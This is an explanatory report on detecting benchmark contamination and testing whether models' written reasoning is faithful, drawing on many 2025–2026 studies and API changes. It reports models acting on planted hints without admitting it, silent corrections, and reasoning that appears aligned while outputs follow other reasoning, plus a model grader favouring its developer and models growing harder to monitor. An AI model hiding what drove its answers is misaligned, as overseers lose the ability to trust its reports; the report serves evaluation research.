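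One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, the number of divisors of 24 other than 1. Given the first 40% of the text, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question verbatim and then answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, wrote a different question about divisors.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly. Neither model can have seen AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench in training, because both sets are newer than the models.

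| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 40% given | 60% given | 80% given | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% given | 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the rest for more than half of MATH-500, a public subset of the MATH benchmark, but for none of the newer problems. Guessing can't plausibly explain this difference. From the same partial text, the model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It may not have memorised the answers, though, because a model that reconstructs the question can then solve it in the ordinary way.

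Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain why reinforcement learning had improved Qwen models' performance on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. When the team repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised MATH-500 answers. However, the new problems were long calculations rather than competition questions, so the two experiments differ in more than contamination.

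### How often completion tests are wrong

In the table, both models completed some AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text. These are false positives, since neither model can have seen the problems. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens, using seven open models and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026.

Exact match produced no false positives when the models were given 40% or 60% of each problem. When they were given 80%, it flagged 8.6% of the AIME problems on average across the seven models. Three of the models might have seen AIME 2025, but the rate was still 6.2% on AIME 2026, which is newer than all seven. The looser criterion, a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75, flagged 2.1% of the problems when 60% of each was given and 13.1% when 80% was given. All seven models were tested on the same 60 problems, so these rates are less certain than if they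 came from 420 separate problems.

AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", which can be all that remains after the first 80% of the text. The 32-word pump puzzle has the same weakness, because only "which day does it first fill up?" remains after 80%, and a model could guess that. After 60%, the missing part starts with the tank's size, 14 litres, which the earlier text does not reveal.

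On MATH-500, with 60% of each problem given, the ROUGE-L criterion flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most 8 words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand preregistered a prediction that stock phrases would account for at least 30% of the flags across all models, but they accounted for 21%. More often, the first part of the problem made its ending predictable, for example by defining a quantity that the last words repeated.

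If an ending is predictable, other models should predict it too. Anand therefore counted a flag as specific only if models from other families did badly at predicting the same problem's ending, with a median ROUGE-L below 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had specific flags on 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% of MATH-500 at the three cut-off points, while the five models from other families never exceeded 3.4%. This control removes guessable endings, but it could hide real contamination if every family had trained on the same problem.

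Completion tests can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek fine-tuned it to make one of its R1-Distill models, which completed only 2.6%, about the same as models from unrelated families. The fine-tuned model may still have benefited from the original model's exposure to the benchmark.

Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and preferring exact match to ROUGE-L. Testers should also run the test on problems in the same style written after the training cutoff, and report the false positives with the main result. By these standards, the 54.6% figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sound evidence of exposure, although 36% of MATH-500 problems have 8 words or fewer left after the first 60%.

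### Repeated answers and "tells"

A model that has memorised an answer may give it in nearly the same words every time. A method called CDD checks for this by generating one answer at temperature 0 and 50 more at a higher temperature, then counting how many of the 50 differ from the first by only a few tokens. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on small, deliberately contaminated models. On the largest of them, CDD did noticeably better than chance in 7 of 27 conditions, while a method based on the probability of the text did so in 26.

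In one condition, the model was trained lightly on a set that contained each contaminated problem ten times. CDD was right 51% of the time and the probability method 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The model had learned from the problems, but its answers still varied in wording. CDD worked well only when training was heavy enough to make the model repeat itself. However, the models had at most 410 million parameters, and CDD's developers had reported better results on models with about 7 billion.

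In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) test how excerpts from similar documents affect a model's predictions. They give the model the true text of a dataset document up to a chosen point and ask for the next token, then ask again with excerpts from three similar documents placed before that text. The excerpts tend to help with unseen text because they show the model the vocabulary and style. A model that has memorised the document often predicts the right token without them, so there are more cases where the excerpts can lead it to a wrong one.

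Each position scores +1 if the added context turns a wrong token into the right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The contamination score is the harmful share of the changes:

$$S = \frac{\text{right to wrong}}{\text{right to wrong} + \text{wrong to right}}$$

In a patent the model had seen, context hurt at 11 positions and helped at 2, so *S* is 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer patent it had not seen, context hurt at 1 position and helped at 10, so *S* is 1/11, or 0.09.

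Only about 10% of positions, called "tells", change. To find them with few calls, the method picks up to 16 positions in each document where the preceding few tokens also occur in the added excerpts. For 100 documents with two queries per position, the test takes at most 3,200 calls.

In validation on 11 open models with known training data, the method reached an average AUC of 0.952, meaning a randomly chosen seen dataset scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one about 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and earlier text-only methods scored between 0.56 and 0.73. With thresholds set to allow about 5% false positives, the method flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and 9 of 179 unseen ones. For single documents the AUC was only 0.78, so the method is much more reliable for a whole benchmark than for any one question in it.

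The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the seen ones, and a simple text classifier with no access to any model could partly tell them apart (AUC 0.72). To check that these differences did not explain their test's results, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, and the test's AUC was still 0.86. They also trained a small model on either GSM8K or MBPP, a set of programming problems, and the score depended on which dataset the model had seen rather than on the type of text. Training on GSM8K alone gave scores of 0.53 for GSM8K and 0.07 for MBPP, and training on MBPP alone gave 0.07 for GSM8K and 0.64 for MBPP.

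The method failed on commercial APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, even with prefill, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, the datasets the team expected to be contaminated scored about the same as controls from 2026. A strong model predicts common text so well that added context changes very little, which leaves few tells to count. MMLU scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models, but because the method was so insensitive, this is little evidence that the models hadn't seen it.

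### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Adapting questions to a model's replies may draw out knowledge that a fixed set of questions misses. OpenAI tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The bug reports, the fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

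OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and could change the system prompt, the question and the prefill in each. After each turn, another model judged how much specific information the reply contained. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

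All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced the new pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given part of a bug report about logins with no username, GPT-5.2 produced a new line of code that checks for a missing username or password. OpenAI calls this the exact fix. The wording matches, but GPT-5.2 put the line above the code that looks in a second place for the username, while the real fix puts it below, so GPT-5.2's repair would behave differently.

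GPT-5, the questioner, received the official fix and the tests as well as the task description, so it could steer a model towards the solution without stating it. For example, a hint that mentions a missing username suggests code that checks for one. The leak check reduces this risk, but it relied on another model to judge whether a hint revealed too much. Gemini's reply is better evidence than GPT-5.2's, because an ID number reveals almost nothing about the fix.

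With 500 tasks, three models and up to 15 turns, the audit also had as many as 22,500 exchanges in which a striking reply could appear. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination, so the audit shows that exposure occurred but not how widespread it was. As a control, a tester could run the same questioner on bugs fixed after the models' training cutoffs, where every strong result would be a false positive. A tester could also give the questioner a false fix with invented names. If the model under test produced those names, they must have come from the questioner. OpenAI did run its questioner on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and weaker cases, with no complete fix reproduced, which suggests the method doesn't produce strong results everywhere.

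OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. These were the hardest tasks, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks.

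These faults make exposure easier to spot. A model is very unlikely to pass a test that requires an unstated name unless it already knows the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. The model seems to have learned this from release notes, not from the benchmark. The recalled information probably changed the result here, unlike in the questioning.

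### How much exposure raises scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how known amounts of contamination affect scores. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models with 10 copies or fewer, but rose sharply at around 100 copies.

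The models improved only by reciting memorized solutions. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back to almost zero, even for models that had seen 316 copies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because a single wrong token can stop the model from recalling the rest. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination.

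Training on even a single copy of the benchmark text made that text much more probable under most of the models, but it didn't help them solve the problems. A contamination test based on log-probabilities could therefore detect exposure that had no effect on the score.

The largest of these models had 344 million weights and could solve almost no MATH problems without having seen them, so it could do well only by reciting memorized answers. In more capable models, part of the improvement from contamination can carry over to unseen problems, at least to similar ones. Olmo 3 improved on the half of MuSR that it had not trained on, and models fine-tuned on knights-and-knaves puzzles got better at new ones.

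### How later training hides exposure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tracked contamination through the training steps that turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model, with or without half the questions from six benchmarks. Including these questions raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%.

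At this stage, several methods based on log-probabilities could detect the contamination. The best, which assumes that the tester knows the kind of data used in training, had an AUC of 0.89. The two methods that used only generated text were already close to chance, at 0.53 and 0.56.

The team then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The best method fell to 0.80, and a simpler one, which uses the average probability of the model's answers, fell from 0.75 to 0.61. With more training, the simpler methods dropped to about chance, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put its remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but their clean baseline had no reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same training scored 40.5%, which reduces the advantage to about 5 points.

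Contamination becomes harder to detect because of clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single training update can change the model. According to the team's analysis, clipping also makes the model about as confident on unseen questions as on seen ones. With clipping switched off, detection stayed almost as good as before. Many developers use training methods that include clipping, so they could hide contamination without intending to.

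Contamination at the very end of training was harder still to detect. The team took finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but even the best detection method averaged an AUC of only 0.59 across the models tested. The models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the half used for training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned knowledge and methods rather than particular solutions. If so, tests for memorised text would detect little, even though the score still overstates how well the model handles other kinds of problem.

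### From exposure to recall

Exposure does not prove that a model recalled its answer. The model may have seen the question too few times to remember it, or it may remember the question and still work out the solution. To find out whether recall affected the score, a tester can combine a completion test with altered problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems whose text it can complete, but 70% of them after the numbers change. For problems it can't complete, the figures are 72% and 68%. The extra fall is

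$$(90 - 70) - (72 - 68) = 16 \text{ points}$$

The 4-point fall in the second group is an estimate of how much harder the new numbers are, and the other 16 points probably come from recalled answers.

A clean result is no proof that the questions were new to the model. Its value depends on how often the test detects contamination that is really there. Suppose a test flags 10% of contaminated benchmarks and 5% of clean ones, which is not far from guessing, and that a tester thinks exposure is as likely as not. If the test finds nothing, the probability of exposure is

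$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 49\%$$

The tester learns almost nothing from a negative result if the test misses most contaminated benchmarks. A test that detected 90% of them would bring the estimated chance of contamination down to about 10%, but nobody has shown that a text-only test is this sensitive on the latest commercial models. Even a perfect test for exact copies would not detect that a model had trained on a reworded version of the question, or on enough similar problems to learn the method.

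## What the model's written reasoning adds

A contamination test can suggest that a model has seen a question, but not that it recalled the answer. If the model prints its chain of thought, a tester can read what looks like an account of how it reached its answer. That account is called faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Testers can grade the steps, check whether the text mentions something known to have changed the answer, edit the text partway through, or remove it and see what the model can still do.

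### Grading the steps

In the pump puzzle, a solver might divide the size of the tank by the net daily gain and round down. In the original, 14 ÷ 3 rounds down to 4, and in the version with new numbers, 27 ÷ 4 rounds down to 6. Both answers are correct, but only because the leak in each version happens to be one litre less than the net gain. If the pump adds 10 litres and 2 leak out, a 14-litre tank fills on day 2, while the rule gives day 1. A tester who sees only answers has to find numbers like these to expose the mistake, but a tester who reads the working can spot it straight away.

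In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs written by 11 models for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had all been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7 points, giving credit for real progress.

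The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 12.6 out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. One of them, o3-mini, averaged 0.9, although it had scored 86.7% on that year's AIME, where only the final answer counts. The olympiad problems are also harder, so the proof requirement doesn't explain the whole difference.

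Flawed logic was the most common error. Models made unjustified leaps, dismissed crucial steps as trivial, or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases held in general. The fifth problem shows how an answer-only grader would miss this. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the expression

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^k$$

is a whole number for every positive *n*. For *n* = 2 it equals $(2^k + 2)/3$, which is a whole number only when *k* is even. A model that then tries a few even values can guess the right answer, all even *k*, without showing that they work for every *n*. QwQ made the opposite mistake. It correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, then gave just "2" as its final answer. An answer-only grader would have rejected the reply without noticing the part that was right.

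Language models were poor substitutes for the experts as graders, even when the prompt included the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs an average of 23.8 points, while the experts gave them 1.2. o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts' overall but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer.

The scores themselves are now out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

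Step grading shows whether an argument is valid but not how the model arrived at it. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' thinking before grading, so the experts saw only the finished proofs and would have given a memorised proof full marks. Of the four best models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three might have seen solutions.

### Planting a hint

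To test whether the text mentions what influenced an answer, a tester needs an influence they already know about. The usual method is to supply one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
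4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases admits to relying on the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an earlier study with this design, found admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs (29%), and the models admitted this in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

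| What the hint tells the model | Admission rate |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth kind moved the hinted option to first place and rarely changed an answer.)

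Differences between studies are not good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have applied a looser standard, and the model behind the API may have changed. The choice of judge also greatly affects the measured rate. The 69.7% figure came from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while a keyword search backed up by three other models gave 82.6% for the same replies. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

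Some answers may also move to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no effect for the written reasoning to mention. A tester can estimate how often this happens by counting moves to wrong options that the hint did not name. If 2% of answers moved to each of those options, about 2% would probably have moved to the hinted option without the hint. These chance moves would make up roughly 7% of the cases Young counted.

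Admissions appeared mostly in the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A tester who can read only the final answer would miss most admissions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) similarly found that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that appear aligned.

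Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

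The hint is analogous to a remembered answer. A model that does not mention the professor's hint may also fail to mention that it recognised the puzzle, so a chain of thought that never cites a known source is weak evidence that the model did not recall the answer.

### Editing the reasoning partway through

If a model's written reasoning guides its answer, changing that reasoning should affect what follows. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took problems that all the models had solved, including 600 from mathematics competitions, and cut each model's chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.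 The model then continued from the altered text eight times.

The models usually recovered, which the team defined as answering correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. With a passage about slavery in its reasoning, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", restated that its problem was about a two-digit number and continued. But recovery often took extra text. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chain of thought by 53% to 665% on average, depending on the model.

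Paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its meaning hurt accuracy more consistently than any other change. It cut expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", from about 15% of sentences to about 7%, and the models continued in the more confident style. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other changes affected only the last step. Adding the word "Wait" after an edit provides better evidence. This raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 points when the edit had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early on.

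In another experiment, a different model took over after the edit, 30% of the way through the reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered 97% to 99% of the time, whichever model had written the beginning. The smallest model recovered only 65% to 67% of the time, even when it continued QwQ's text. Recovery from that point depended much more on which model continued than on the text it was given.

The model may have recovered by checking the altered text against the problem, or by remembering the answer, which it could do no matter how the text was altered. The mathematics problems came from a public collection, so the experiment can't rule out recall. Repeating it on newly written problems would help distinguish the two explanations.

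Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used edits to measure faithfulness directly. They started a model's thinking with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then compared the result with an unedited run. To pass, the model's reasoning and answer must support the same position within each run, unless the model explicitly justifies a change. The flawed argument must also change the position of either its later reasoning or its answer. Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of the cases counted failed.

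Many of the failures were what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, where the written reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without explaining why. These were more likely in mathematics and programming, where an error has to be fixed to reach a correct result. Pass rates were 28% in mathematics and 24% in programming, compared with 70% on legal questions.

Under this definition, a model also fails if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original position, because neither its later reasoning nor its answer has changed position. A careful reasoner should do this, so the failures don't show that half of all written reasoning is fake. The silent corrections are better evidence that the text leaves something out.

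Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on a model whose provider hides or summarises its chain of thought, because they need to edit the exact text and have the model continue from the edited version as if it were its own. Han and colleagues note that even when the text is visible, closed APIs often use checks, such as digital signatures, that interfere with editing. They tried pasting the flawed argument into the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had said.

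### Taking the text away

A tester can also make a model answer at once and compare the result with its usual performance. Researchers often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the problems that the model solves half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems without written reasoning. He found that the horizon was doubling every nine months. If that continued, a year later it would be

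$$3.5 \times 2^{12/9} \approx 8.8 \text{ minutes}$$

Newer results are well above this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The Institute and Greenblatt may have measured difficulty differently, so the gap between 9 and 40 minutes is only a rough sign that progress has sped up.

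OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in model design. If this is right, the ability should keep growing as base models improve.

A model that gives a correct answer immediately may have worked it out internally, so such an answer is no longer good evidence of recall. But the model may still have recalled it, so a test without written reasoning needs new problems as much as any other test does.

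When the text does help, part of the benefit may come from its length. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 answer competition problems without written reasoning, but placed meaningless text, such as a count from 1 upwards, before the answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, although the count contains no intermediate results. The model might also have taken the prompt as a sign that the problem deserved more care. A tester could check for this by describing the numbers as a distraction.

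Filler is a useful control for measuring what the content of a chain of thought adds. Suppose that full written reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 45% to 90%, and filler alone raised it to 51%. Filler could then account for 6 of the 45 points gained, and the other 39 would depend on what the model wrote.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on questions about what other people think or know. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, but the ordinary models won every comparison on a second and most on a third. The two kinds of model also differ in their training, so switching reasoning on and off in a single model would better isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

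### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation does not prove that the reasoning behind an answer was bad. A native speaker can tell that "Every child have studied" is ungrammatical and still give a false rule for why. Similarly, a model might use a sound general method and describe a different one. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes models that reached correct answers despite errors in their reasoning text. It also cites the view that faithfulness tests measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not how the model works inside.

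The hint experiments give this defence little support. The model switched from its own answer to one the tester had chosen because it was wrong, then often gave an argument that left out the reason for the switch. Silent corrections fit the defence better, since the model reached the right answer in some way that the text did not show, though it could have been recalling the answer from memory.

A tester with an open model could use the pump puzzle to separate the two. In the version where the pump is off every third day, the level on day 3 is 6 litres, but the tester could insert a step that puts it at 11. A model that relied on this step would get 9 litres after the night's leak and 14 the next day, and would answer day 4, which is also the stored answer to the original puzzle. If the model instead gave the correct answer, day 8, without mentioning the error, neither the text nor the stored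 answer could explain it. The model would probably have worked out the levels without writing them down.

Because a model's written explanation may be wrong, testers need other evidence of sound reasoning, mainly from how the model handles altered and new problems. The explanation is most informative on problems that the model can't solve without writing, because it must then rely on the text for some of the work. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer problems meet this condition. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chain of thought contains, which is another reason not to treat it as a transcript of their reasoning.

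## What the interface hides and how the service changes

Evaluators can read or edit a model's reasoning only if the API returns it. Many other tests depend on particular API features, some of which providers have withdrawn from their newest models.

### Features that tests depend on

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log-probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets the temperature or includes a prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

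| Missing feature | Example from 2026 | What a tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | GPT-6 Astra | The order test for contamination, and direct comparison of the probabilities of two sentences |
| Custom temperature | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Tests that compare an answer at temperature 0 with answers at higher temperatures |
| Prefill | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The cleanest way to make a chat model continue a half-quoted problem or a flawed argument |
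| Full reasoning text | OpenAI's hosted models, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Grading of the reasoning steps, and edits partway through |
| A fixed version behind the name | OpenAI's "chat-latest" | Comparison of results from different dates |

OpenAI's hosted models don't return their raw chain of thought, but its open-weight gpt-oss models do, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves out its reasoning text unless the user asks for a summary. If an experimenter plants a hint in the prompt and the summary omits it, the result is hard to interpret, because the hint may be missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary.

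The API for Claude Fable 5.2 also returns an error if a tester changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

Some other models do return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.) They got log-probabilities from 164, including endpoints for every available xAI model and many open-weight models.

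A gateway can also handle a setting differently from the developer's API. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the gateway ignores temperature settings for that model. A researcher could therefore request temperature 0, receive no error and report a setting that had no effect.

### Hidden instructions, routing and tools

A product can add instructions that the tester never sees. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the length of the model's messages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the line caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which engineers found by testing the prompt with individual lines removed. The API was unaffected, so the same model could score differently in the product and through the API.

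A request can also go to the wrong server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. After one misrouted request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. A tester could therefore have received a long run of degraded answers and wrongly treated them as independent in a statistical test.

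Some services do extra model work before returning a single answer. In the "pro" mode of OpenAI's recent models, the service charges for all of this work but shows the tester only the result. The score therefore describes the whole process, not one ordinary run of the model.

A hidden calculator would ruin an arithmetic test. Multiplying two numbers of *d* digits by the school method takes *d*² single-digit products. Suppose a model gets each product right 99% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of a correct answer is then

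$$0.99^{d^2}$$

Suppose a model working without a calculator has a multiplication accuracy of 78% for 5-digit numbers, 37% for 10-digit numbers and 2% for 20-digit numbers. If the service passes every problem to a calculator, accuracy is 100% at all three lengths, and the tester may conclude that the model has mastered long multiplication.

The calculator can also create a false sign of memorisation. Suppose the model alone would solve 40% of the sums in base 10 and 35% in base 9, and the calculator handles only base 10. The tester would see accuracy fall from 100% to 35% and might attribute it to memorisation, although the model's own accuracy differs by only 5 percentage points. This is less likely with an API than in a chat app, because the tester normally chooses which tools to include in an API request.

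### Changes behind a model's name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to changes in these services by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers seemed to fall sharply, and far less of its code ran as written.

Critics pointed out that the original test contained only prime numbers. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, but both score 50% on a balanced set. GPT-4 had largely switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". Part of the drop in working code was due to formatting, because the June version put marks around its code and the grader tried to run them as code. The study showed that behaviour had changed, but not that ability had fallen as much as the scores. As Chauvin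 and colleagues note, the two versions were openly presented as different models, so the study is not evidence of secret changes.

Providers deliberately point some model names to new versions. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" in May 2026 and pointed it to a new version in June, August and October. A dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" is safer for research than one such as "gpt-6-astra", which does not show which version is in use.

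A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at processing images, and advised users to rerun evaluations that involved images. In November, Anthropic listed three older Claude models whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its source. For one of them, a request with a non-default temperature may produce text without the watermark, which suggests the watermark affects how the software picks tokens. If the watermark was new to these models, their replies could have changed slightly without any change to their weights.

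To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for varying periods over more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They compared each day's averages with the previous day's, and flagged a change when the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to what was usual for that endpoint.

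They found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of 42.8 years of monitoring one endpoint, or 0.86 a year. At that rate, the chance that an endpoint changes during a three-month study is

$$1 - e^{-0.86 \times 0.25} \approx 19\%$$

The rate varied between providers, however. The team flagged no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the average rate. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can host and users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they couldn't share details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly.

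### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A provider might substitute a cheaper model to save money, or redirect requests when a server is busy, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check for this using only text:

1. Collect several replies to each of a set of prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the API.
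2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the average number of matches within the trusted set, within the API set and between the two sets.
4. Combine the averages into a measure of distance:

$$D = \text{matches within trusted set} + \text{matches within API set} - 2 \times \text{matches between sets}$$

If pairs of replies within each set match at 12 positions on average but pairs from different sets match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models it should be close to 0. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

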